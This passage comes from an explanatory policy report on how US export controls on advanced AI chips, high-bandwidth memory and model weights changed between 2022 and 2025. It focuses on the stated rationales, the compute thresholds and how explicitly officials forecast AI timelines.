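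Bateman later made an objection that depends on how fast AI advances. He accepted that China would face growing problems as the best AI systems required more and better chips. But he told Defense News that if a war over Taiwan broke out in the next five or ten years, its outcome "wouldn't depend on artificial intelligence". He said it would depend on things like political will and China's ability to land troops, and that China already had many of the chips it needed. An official who expected AI to transform warfare by 2027 or 2032 could have disputed this, but Estevez and Kendler made no such prediction when they explained the rule that autumn.

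## How did the stated reasons change in 2023 and 2024?

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made large AI models central to its case for the chip controls. It argued that China could use these models to design better weapons and run military operations. By December 2024, BIS was describing slower Chinese progress in advanced AI as an aim in its own right. Officials had also begun to discuss how fast AI was improving, but their main rules and speeches contained no forecast of when it would reach a particular level.

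### How Nvidia kept selling to China

The 2022 rule covered only chips whose links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia could keep selling powerful chips in China if it slowed the links. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In March 2023 it introduced the H800, a version of the H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Both chips kept the total processing performance (TPP) of the originals.

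Slower links make it harder, but not impossible, to train a large model on thousands of chips. An exchange of data that takes one second on H100s takes 2.25 seconds on H800s, but the calculations between exchanges take the same time on both. Developers can also arrange the work so that chips keep calculating while they exchange data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

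When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls in October 2023, it wrote that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it covered. BIS was therefore judging the 2022 rule by how well it had limited AI model training, a purpose the bureau had barely mentioned a year earlier.

### The new chip test

BIS dropped the condition about links, so any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license for China, however slowly it exchanged data. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it had kept the condition, but the new test contains no such limit.

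BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. It wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting around the TPP limit with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The new test put data center chips into two groups:

- **Stricter group:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92
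- **Lighter group:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimeters. If a company split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimeters. Under the 2022 rule, the company could have sold all three freely. Under the 2023 rule, each chip's density of about 6 puts it in the stricter group. To stay out of both groups, the company would have to spread each chip over more than 520 square millimeters, nearly doubling the silicon needed for the same performance.

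Sellers of chips in the lighter group could notify BIS before shipping to China instead of applying for a license, and BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object. The same procedure applied to the most powerful chips that were not meant for data centers, such as those in the best gaming computers. BIS exempted weaker chips of that kind altogether. It also asked the public how to narrow the limits further, so that they covered only chips that raised concerns about "training large-scale AI systems".

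BIS asked whether manufacturers could build chips that were physically unable to work together in large numbers, and offered to exempt such chips from the controls. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but data moving in or out of the group would be limited to one gigabyte per second. Secret keys stored in tamperproof hardware would let each chip recognize the others. BIS wrote that this could prevent the training of large models "while allowing AI training capabilities at a small or medium scale".

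At full speed, a group of 256 H100s would need about 15 months for a training run of 10^25 operations, and a developer could not easily add more groups to finish sooner. But a military laboratory could still use such a group to train many smaller systems, such as ones that recognize vehicles in drone footage. BIS was only asking for ideas and did not promise to accept any design, but it was willing to consider letting China have chips with many military uses if they could not train the largest models. That willingness is better evidence of what worried BIS than the general statements about military modernization at the start of the rule.

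BIS also required a license to send the chips almost anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in China. Without this requirement, BIS wrote, Chinese companies could set up data centers in other countries and "continue to train their AI models" there. BIS did not restrict renting chips remotely, but it asked cloud companies how they might identify customers who were developing large models. It suggested that a future rule could be based on a model's size, training data or training compute.

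### How BIS connected AI models to weapons

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published one rule on chips and another on chipmaking equipment, and it repeated many of its 2022 arguments in both. In the equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it again wrote that AI improved military planning and electronic warfare. In the chip rule, it repeated these points and those about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles in response to a commenter who complained that the controls were bad for trade. It also repeated its arguments about surveillance and military-civil fusion.

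In 2022, BIS mostly described chips and supercomputers as tools for designing weapons and planning operations. In 2023, it argued that China would use the chips to train AI models, and then use the models to improve its weapons. In the chip preamble, BIS singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" because they could help China design and use both conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

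Thirteen days after BIS released the rules on October 17, President Biden legally defined the term "dual-use foundation model" in an executive order. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later proposed rules to carry out the order's reporting requirements for companies developing such models and for owners of very large computing clusters.

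A model can meet that definition without being close to AGI. For example, it could be very good at chemistry or hacking but poor at most office work. BIS's phrase "capabilities of concern" therefore refers to dangerous skills and doesn't imply that AGI was near.

BIS also expected the most advanced, or "frontier", models to have military uses, including cyberattacks, unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons. It said these models had "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". The word "potential" makes this a cautious claim about what AI could become.

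BIS also cited military uses when it separately added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List. It said the companies had developed "large AI models and AI chips for defense purposes". Thea Kendler said in remarks printed in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* that the controls covered items for developing advanced AI and other applications that "will be critical to next generation military capabilities".

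Outside experts noticed the change but explained its purpose differently. The law firm Akin wrote in *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) that the rules were aimed largely at preventing China from developing frontier models. CSET, a Georgetown center, wrote in its *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* that the rules were meant to stop China from using those models to develop weapons. CSET's reading is closer to what BIS wrote, but Akin's fits the design of the chip test better, because BIS restricted the chips that could train large models whatever their buyers intended to do with them.

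### What BIS said about time

The clearest statement about the pace of technology is in BIS's reply to a comment about Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech. BIS wrote that the first controls had "resulted from the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve sensitive national security activities. It added this explanation later, having not given it in the 2022 preamble. BIS did not say which technologies were advancing quickly or where they would be in five years, and in the next sentence it described the controls as a response to "current" threats.

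BIS could have said more about the future in its replies to two other comments. One commenter predicted that AI would become more important over time and that China would come under growing pressure to keep up. BIS replied that it "acknowledges" the comment, then discussed military-civil fusion and human rights. Another commenter warned that unmonitored AI and supercomputers could become a threat to the whole world, and BIS replied only "BIS agrees."

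In the equipment preamble, BIS wrote that China was working to build, by 2027, a military that could deter the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan. That date is a deadline for the Chinese armed forces, and an official could take it seriously without expecting any particular advance in AI before then. BIS came closer to a prediction about AI when it wrote that advanced memory chips would let new weapons use data analysis and autonomy in ways "essential to the twenty-first century battlefield". The 2023 rules score 1 on the scale of explicitness because BIS expected AI to become more important in war but gave no date.

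Some of BIS's reasoning suggests that it did not expect the critical window to be short. BIS restricted parts that Chinese companies needed to build their own chipmaking machines, including machines for older kinds of chips. It argued that stopping China from developing an equipment industry would support the "longer-term effectiveness" of the controls. An official who thought the next three years would decide the competition would have had less reason to care about this. But the evidence is weak, since an official who was unsure how long the competition would last would also want the controls to keep working.

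BIS also cited the leadership paragraph of the Export Control Reform Act to explain why it had tried not to damage American technology companies, rather than to argue for tougher controls. It conceded to one critic that some Chinese weapons systems "may not rely on the most advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips), but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did need them.

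### From the "small yard" to Raimondo's warning

Officials publicly presented the controls as narrow. In a speech at the Brookings Institution on April 27, 2023, Sullivan described American policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of important technologies. He said the chip restrictions were based on straightforward national security concerns and applied to a narrow slice of technology and a few countries that wanted to challenge the United States militarily. He rejected China's description of the restrictions as a technology blockade.

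His case for the chip controls scores 0 because it made no claim about future AI. It is also in some tension with his statement seven months earlier that the United States had to keep the largest possible lead in foundational technologies such as chips. A government can protect only a few technologies and seek that lead in each. But AI has so many civilian uses that restricting the chips it runs on affects far more than weapons, as many of the companies that commented on the 2022 rule had complained.

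Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke on December 2, 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defense officials and executives. She told chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get just under a limit and it enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She acknowledged that some executives in the audience were unhappy about losing revenue, but said national security mattered more.

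Raimondo described AI itself as what China must not get, without linking it to a particular weapon. That goal is broader than the one in the rules, but she said nothing about how capable AI would become or when. Her warning went further than her department's actions. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the October 2023 limits, and BIS did not restrict it before the Biden administration left office.

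More formal statements changed less. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its spring 2024 press release on corrections to the 2023 rules, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, again began with China's ability to buy such chips. Someone who read only the press releases could easily have missed the new emphasis on large AI models.

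### The 2024 memorandum and the pace of AI

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024. It was the administration's most detailed statement about AI and national security, though it did not change the chip controls. He told agencies to adopt AI faster, attract foreign experts and protect American AI companies from spies. He also told intelligence agencies to identify weak points in the AI supply chain, which includes chips.

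The memorandum explained why officials expected AI to keep improving. Developers were finding better algorithms, chips were becoming more efficient, companies were investing more, and training data sets were growing. According to the memorandum, nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but these causes of recent progress showed little sign of weakening. It concluded that AI might continue to become more powerful and more general. This argument scores 1 because it applies to the next few years, if it applies at all, but the memorandum did not say what AI would be able to do by the end of that period.

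Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day at the National Defense University in Washington. He said the many scientists, company leaders and engineers he had spoken to over the previous four years agreed that AI would transform their era, but disagreed about how far and how fast it would advance. He said the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

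He discussed timelines unusually directly for such a senior official, but chose not to make a forecast. The years he named were points the government should prepare for, so the speech also scores 1. He warned that the United States could waste its lead if it was slow to put AI to use, but he didn't say that whoever led in a particular year would stay ahead.

Sullivan's position still gives timelines a role in policy. An official who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 can't honestly predict that it will arrive by then, but may still want to restrict chips in case it does. This reasoning would score low on the scale of explicitness, even though the official takes short timelines seriously. Sullivan did not say in the speech whether he applied this reasoning to the chip controls.

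### Why BIS restricted memory in December 2024

The administration's next chip rules, released on December 2, 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the earlier chip test did not cover. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right next to the processor, and it can supply data much faster than ordinary memory.

Memory speed matters because an AI chip can't work until its data arrives. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read essentially all of it to produce each new word, or part of a word, for a single user. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it can produce at most about 48 words a second. With ordinary server memory running at 300 gigabytes per second, the same processor could produce only about four. Companies can get more from each read by serving many users at once,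 but they still need fast memory to do this well. Training also needs fast memory.

China could make some AI processors, but it depended on foreign companies, mainly in South Korea, for HBM. By restricting HBM, BIS could limit how many useful AI chips China produced, even if Chinese factories made more processors. The new limit was a bandwidth of two gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory stack, and BIS noted that every HBM product then in production exceeded it. BIS also created a license exception for some shipments.

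The rest of the package dealt with China's ability to make chips. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. BIS also added 140 entities to the Entity List and removed three companies from a program that let trusted buyers receive certain goods without individual licenses. It put special restrictions on foreign-made goods for 16 listed entities, nine of which were newly added to the list.

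*Advanced Computing SME Rule*, a slide presentation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes these 16 as "fabs of concern" (a fab is a chip factory). Two new foreign direct product rules extended US authority over equipment made abroad, including some machines that merely contained a chip made with American technology. BIS exempted equipment from a list of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which the United States had persuaded to adopt their own controls.

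In the official summary of the main rule, reproduced in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security December 5, 2024* (2024), BIS called high-bandwidth memory "important for advanced computing" and said it wanted to impair China's ability to make advanced chips. The law firm Kelley Drye describes the purpose more fully in *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, saying that China could use such chips in advanced weapons, AI and advanced computing, all of which had significant military applications.

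BIS stated more ambitious aims in its press release. It called HBM critical for training AI models and running them at scale, and said the whole package was meant both to slow China's development of advanced AI that had "the potential to change the future of warfare" and to hold back China's domestic chip industry.

In October 2022, BIS wanted to keep chips out of Chinese weapons programs. Two years later, it wanted to slow China's development of AI because AI might change warfare in general. This is still a military argument, which BIS could have made without any view about AGI. BIS did not say how much time it hoped to gain or what it expected to happen in that time. The 2024 announcement scores 1.

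### The wording side by side

The 2022 and 2023 columns below cover the preambles. The 2024 column covers the December rules and their announcement. It also includes the October memorandum and Sullivan's speech, because the December announcement did not discuss the pace of AI. Each entry has its own level on the scale.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 | October–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military use** | Chips and supercomputers help China design nuclear weapons and missiles and plan operations. **Level 0** | AI models can improve the design and use of weapons and speed up military decisions. **Level 0** | Advanced chips have military uses in weapons, AI and computing. **Level 0** |
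| **AI capability** | China uses AI for military and surveillance purposes and may develop it further. **Level 0** | Frontier models have "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". **Level 1** | Advanced AI has "the potential to change the future of warfare". **Level 1** |
| **Time** | China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030; no forecast of what AI will do. **Level 0** | The 2022 controls resulted from "the speed of the technological advancements"; China has a military goal for 2027. **Level 0** | AI progress shows little sign of slowing, but its course is uncertain; the government must prepare for a range of outcomes in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. **Level 1** |

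## Why did the January 2025 diffusion framework treat the next few years as decisive?

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. An unnamed senior White House official told reporters that the United States was in "a critical window" in its competition with China. Officials who spoke under their own names were more cautious. In the press release and fact sheet, they described AI as powerful and fast-improving but did not say when it would reach any particular level.

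### How the scheme worked

Before 2025, Chinese companies could get American chips through other countries, by buying from smugglers or renting chips in foreign data centers. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the new rule would make it hard for competitors to use "smuggling and remote access," The Washington Times (2025) reported. A rule that covered only China could not do that. Harithas (2025) observed in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the government was now deciding where chips could go and how their owners must secure them, as well as who could buy them.

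The Bureau of Industry and Security required a license to send the most powerful data center chips to any country, but it exempted many buyers or promised them a license, depending on where they were and where their parent company had its headquarters. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) described the main routes to an exemption or a license, and the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave most of the quantities.

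| Buyer | Treatment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in 18 close allies and partners, with headquarters there or in the United States | No license needed | None |
| Buyers of small quantities outside embargoed countries | No license needed | About 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer |
| Other buyers in the rest of the world | Presumption of approval until their country reaches its cap, then denial | About 50,000 H100s for each country, or 100,000 if its government signs an agreement with Washington |
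| Vetted companies from any country without an arms embargo ("national" authorization) | One authorization for data centers in specified places | About 320,000 H100s over two years |
| Vetted companies from the United States and the 18 partners ("universal" authorization) | One authorization for data centers around the world | Limits on the share of chips in each place |
| Buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of denial | Applies to any quantity |

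The 18 partners were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* (2025). Each buyer there still had to certify once that it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without permission.

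BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), while the White House gave them in "advanced GPUs", GPU being a common name for this kind of chip. In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a small buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year. The White House translated this as roughly 1,700 GPUs, which makes about 15,800 TPP each, the figure for an H100. The country cap for 2025 through 2027 therefore comes to:

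50,000 × 15,800 = 790 million TPP

Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast recorded the day the rule came out, that Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 H100s in one data center in Tennessee. Most countries could buy only half that many over three years. Even so, 50,000 H100s working together at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, which was the training compute threshold at which BIS controlled a model's weights.

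The cap would have become tighter as models grew. If the largest training runs used 10^26 operations in 2025 and four times as many each year after that, the same 50,000 chips would need about three months to match the largest run of 2026 and about a year to match that of 2027. A fixed cap holds a country back from the frontier only if the largest runs keep growing, so the design makes most sense on the assumption that they would.

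Countries could also host far more chips than the cap, because BIS did not count small orders or chips belonging to vetted companies against it. Twenty universities and hospitals that each bought 1,700 H100s a year would have added 102,000 chips over three years.

The limits on vetted American companies had more to do with where the chips ended up. Such a company had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and partner countries combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. With a million H100s, it could install up to 250,000 in the rest of the world, but only 70,000 in, say, Kenya. The White House wrote that this would let trusted companies expand quickly "while keeping frontier training at home". Allen thought the rule would redirect Nvidia's sales without reducing them, since Nvidia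 had already sold every chip TSMC could make for it.

### What BIS wrote about the future of AI

In the opening of the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted the passage of the Export Control Reform Act on keeping American leadership in science and technology. BIS used the passage to explain a delay that gave companies until May to study the rule and comment on it. It wrote that it was imposing new requirements on a "rapidly developing industry" and that allowing this time was the best way to further American leadership.

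BIS wrote that AI models had shown "striking performance improvements" over the past decade in areas such as reasoning, coding and image recognition. It said they could increasingly support AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and could help ordinary people write code or use scientific tools. BIS said only that improvements "may continue as AI developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models".

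The preamble's next claim was firmer. Experts from across the government had determined that as models continued to improve, they *would* enable malicious actors to do things that posed "profound risks" to national security and foreign policy. But BIS did not say when the models would improve or when the risks would arise, so this part scores 1 on the scale of explicitness.

BIS took its list of dangers from a February 2024 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The list covers advanced military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. BIS gave the most detail on chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could provide instructions and troubleshooting that would let non-experts make such weapons cheaply.

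The White House treated some of these dangers as present, writing that "countries of concern" were already using AI, including AI made in the United States, in such ways. Officials also kept the original argument for the chip controls. They said the rule was meant to stop AI from fueling Beijing's military development, according to Axios' *Commerce unveils global AI export controls* (2025). The press release, the fact sheet, and the opening paragraphs of the preamble do not list the loss of human control over AI among the dangers.

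### The "critical window" briefing

Officials said more about urgency in spoken remarks than in written documents. Raimondo and Sullivan briefed reporters by telephone on January 12, and Biden gave a foreign policy speech at the State Department the next day. NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* quotes Raimondo, and the Lexington Institute's *Biden’s Parting Shot on AI* quotes the president. The anonymous remark about a critical window comes from Defense One (2025).

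| Speaker or author | Words | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Estevez, head of BIS, in the press release | AI "will only grow more powerful" | 1 |
| White House fact sheet | The United States "must act decisively to lead this transition" | 1 |
| Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | As AI becomes more powerful, the risks "become even more intense" | 1 |
| President Biden | AI "has the power to reshape economies, governments, national security, entire societies" | 1 |
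| Anonymous senior White House official | "We're in a critical window right now" | 2 |

Biden's sentence describes something close to transformative AI, but he did not say when the technology would do these things. The anonymous official went further than any of the chip rules from 2022 to 2024, none of which scored above 1. The official called the American lead in AI models fragile, said estimates put it at six to 18 months, and concluded that "every minute counts".

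A lead of that size measures how long China would need to match today's American models, and does not forecast what AI will be able to do. Two people could agree that China was a year behind even if one expected AGI in two years and the other in twenty, but they would disagree about how much that year mattered.

According to ARPU's *Biden Administration Unveils Strict Chip Controls to Curb China's AI Progress*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report, a senior official said that "time is really of the essence" and hoped that the Trump administration would not delay the rule. The official also had a practical reason to stress urgency, because Biden's staff could not put the rule into practice themselves and had to persuade their successors to do it.

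"Every minute counts" is in some tension with the 120 days that BIS gave companies to comply, which is two thirds of a six-month lead. Raimondo called the comment period "very long" and hoped the next administration would take full advantage of it. Michael Horowitz, who wrote an explainer on the rule for the Council on Foreign Relations, told Breaking Defense (2025) that he understood officials had lengthened the comment period because of industry's concerns. BIS did limit the effect of the delay by announcing that it would count exports against the country caps from January 1, so a government that rushed its orders through before May would only have used up its allowance sooner.

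The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the caps for 2025 through 2027 in its FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It wrote that a "three-year roadmap" would give industry predictability while reducing the risks from the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". It said it had not set amounts for later years because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing. This explanation is consistent with a belief that 2028 would be too late, but also with uncertainty about conditions after 2027, so the caps may not reflect an official estimate of how long the critical window would last.

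Allen said on the podcast that the administration thought "we're only a handful of years away from this transformative moment," and he called the rule a "break glass in case of emergency" tool. His evidence was mostly about the AI companies. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. The best models had scored about 5 percent a month earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AGI during Trump's term. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, had just written in the Wall Street Journal that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027.

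Allen talked to government officials about the rule, so his reading deserves some weight, but he did not quote any of them on this point. According to Export Compliance Daily, Sullivan said that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months to write the rule, and the White House described ten months of talks with companies, Congress and allies. Officials were therefore working on the framework long before OpenAI announced o3, which counts against part of Allen's reading. The result may have made them more eager to finish, but so would the approaching end of Biden's term.

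### The argument behind the window

To conclude that the next few years will be decisive, an official needs something like the following premises:

1. More computing power produces more capable AI.
2. AI is improving quickly.
3. An early lead tends to grow, or at least becomes hard to overturn.
4. Companies and governments are now choosing where the largest data centers will be, and those choices will be hard to reverse.

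Officials stated the first two premises openly. BIS called large clusters of chips "necessary to train" the most advanced models, and Estevez said that AI had been "rapidly progressing over the last decade". The law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), likewise gives the purpose as further restricting chips "sufficient to train advanced AI models". But the preamble's remark about "scale and efficiency" suggests a problem with relying on the first premise. If developers learn to train equally good models with fewer chips, a country can do more with 50,000 chips than the people who set the cap intended.

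Sullivan stated most of the fourth premise. He said in the press release that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". At the briefing, he compared AI with batteries and other industries that the United States had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules* (2025). Biden compared AI with computer chips in the same way.

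This is a good argument for acting before the data centers are built, but it does not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough. People can regret losing battery factories without expecting a breakthrough in batteries. The comparison is imperfect because owners replace AI chips every few years and could put the next generation somewhere else, although the power supplies, buildings and skilled workers are harder to move.

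The third premise matters most, since without it a country that falls behind can catch up later. Officials left it largely unstated. Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend" American leadership, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The second phrase suggests one way a lead could last. Countries that build their systems on American chips and cloud services may find it expensive to switch, and their payments help American companies develop better models. Leads work this way in many industries and usually take a long time to build.

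A more dramatic version is that advanced AI will help its owners build better AI, so that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. This would explain why every minute counted, but neither the press release nor the fact sheet contains it. It also fits poorly with the anonymous official's view that the American lead was fragile. A fragile lead does not grow by itself, so it can be decisive only if something is about to make it permanent. Anyone making this argument then has to say what that is and when it will happen.

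### Objections from companies and capped countries

Nvidia called the restrictions "unprecedented and misguided", said they threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide, and complained that officials had drafted them "in secret". CNN's *Biden unveils last round of AI chip curbs aimed at China, Russia* (2025) named Oracle, which runs data centers around the world, as another fierce critic. According to Allen, much of the industry's anger was about procedure, because companies had ten days to comment on a very complicated policy. Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers. She also said she expected changes after the comment period, as Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025) reported.

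Nvidia also complained about the rule's purpose, writing in a blog post quoted by Dawn (2025) that the rules were "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" but would do nothing for American security. Sullivan responded with the argument about smuggling and remote access. That argument justifies tracking where chips go in third countries, but it is a weaker reason to limit what an honest buyer in Portugal can own. For those limits, officials relied more on the argument about keeping the largest data centers in trusted places.

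Boak and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Biden's administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* that the restrictions affected about 120 countries, including Mexico, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland, and that European Union officials were concerned. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt, so the rule divided the single market in two. A Portuguese company could still rent chips in Spain for most purposes, but a very large data center in Portugal would need an operator with special authorization.

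Officials told Allen that being an ally was not enough to get on the list. A country also needed a record of cooperating with the United States on sensitive technology and preventing smuggling. Allen said that large numbers of chips had been smuggled to China through Singapore, and that Israel had a similar problem. An unnamed official told reporters that small orders from capped countries would now move faster because buyers would no longer need a license for them. The White House said such orders were the "overwhelming majority".

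Microsoft's position hardened over the following weeks. In January its president, Brad Smith, was confident that the company could meet the security standards and still serve its customers worldwide. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), published at the end of February, Microsoft asked the new administration to abolish the caps and stop putting friendly countries in a "second tier", but to keep the security standards. Those standards would still have made smuggling harder, but without caps the government would have had much less say over where companies built.

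Other critics warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the rule would crush American leadership in semiconductors. Sullivan replied that the rule gave partners "incentives" to use trusted vendors, both American and local. Allen argued that for most countries the alternative to American chips was "no AI chips", because China had few to sell. Huawei, China's best designer of AI chips, had used shell companies to get most of them made by TSMC, which had since cut it off. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process only about 20,000 wafers a month with its best technology, and it needed them for phones and laptops too.

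If Allen was right, the United States could set terms as long as Chinese factories could not supply the world. This is a different kind of critical window, because its length depends on chip manufacturing in China, not on the pace of AI.

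## Why did the framework control model weights and set a training-compute threshold?

Limits on chips can slow a country that wants to train its own AI models, but they don't stop it from stealing a finished one. In the diffusion framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities much easier. This was the most specific prediction about AI in the chip rules up to that point.

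### What the new classification covered

BIS gave the weights a new code on its control list, 4E091. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described this as the first export control on AI models. By default, BIS would approve license applications for the 18 partner countries and deny them for everywhere else.

Companies from the United States and the partner countries could also keep the weights in most other places without a license, if they stored them securely. Microsoft, for example, could have kept a controlled model in its own data center in Kenya, but it would have needed a license to give a copy to a Kenyan bank, and BIS would probably have refused to grant one. The bank could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on that.

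BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) concluded that few closed models above the threshold would fall outside this claim, but questioned whether foreign developers would learn of it or accept it. BIS never learned whether they would, because it stopped enforcement before the compliance deadline and removed 4E091 in November 2026.

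### Why BIS wanted to control weights

BIS argued that weights are the hardest part of an advanced model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's general design, and competitors can work out much of the supporting code. But producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months.

Weights are also easy to copy. A model with 405 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Eleven H100s have enough memory to hold it, so a thief could run the model with a small fraction of the chips needed to train it. BIS also said that someone with the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make weapons. It called the potential risks from even one diversion "extreme", since a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

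The security conditions reflected this concern. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text, data centers had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to limit that connection to a few well-defined functions.

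### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

The rule contains a method for counting training operations. In a simple model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every piece of training data. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computing again, which makes six operations in total. For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words:

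training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, in July 2024. It had trained the model's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimated that 10^26 was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the control would not affect any existing model.

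A training run of 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s would take longer than the 23 days needed at full speed, because chips spend part of a run waiting for data. If each H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, all 50,000 complete 2 × 10^19 a second and need 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

Most countries' caps allowed about that many chips, so a country that put them all in one data center could have trained a model above the threshold. BIS still described the models these countries could develop as "short of the frontier", which fits its expectation that the largest models would keep growing.

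### Where the number came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than that. At the time, outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. BIS kept the number but used it to trigger a license requirement, which is much stricter than a reporting requirement.

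In the framework's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for the threshold. First, a lower threshold would be ineffective because companies already stored smaller models around the world and foreign developers also offered them. Second, technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, "will significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.

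The first reason justifies a threshold above the training compute of the models that existed in January 2025, but not any particular number. The second reason is specific, but BIS did not explain why the danger would rise sharply at 10^26 operations rather than at half or twice that amount.

The framework also omitted the executive order's lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the one for other models. BIS left it out even though its main example of how AI could help non-experts make weapons was a model trained on chemical or biological data. A specialized model of that kind could be trained with far too little compute for 4E091 to cover it.

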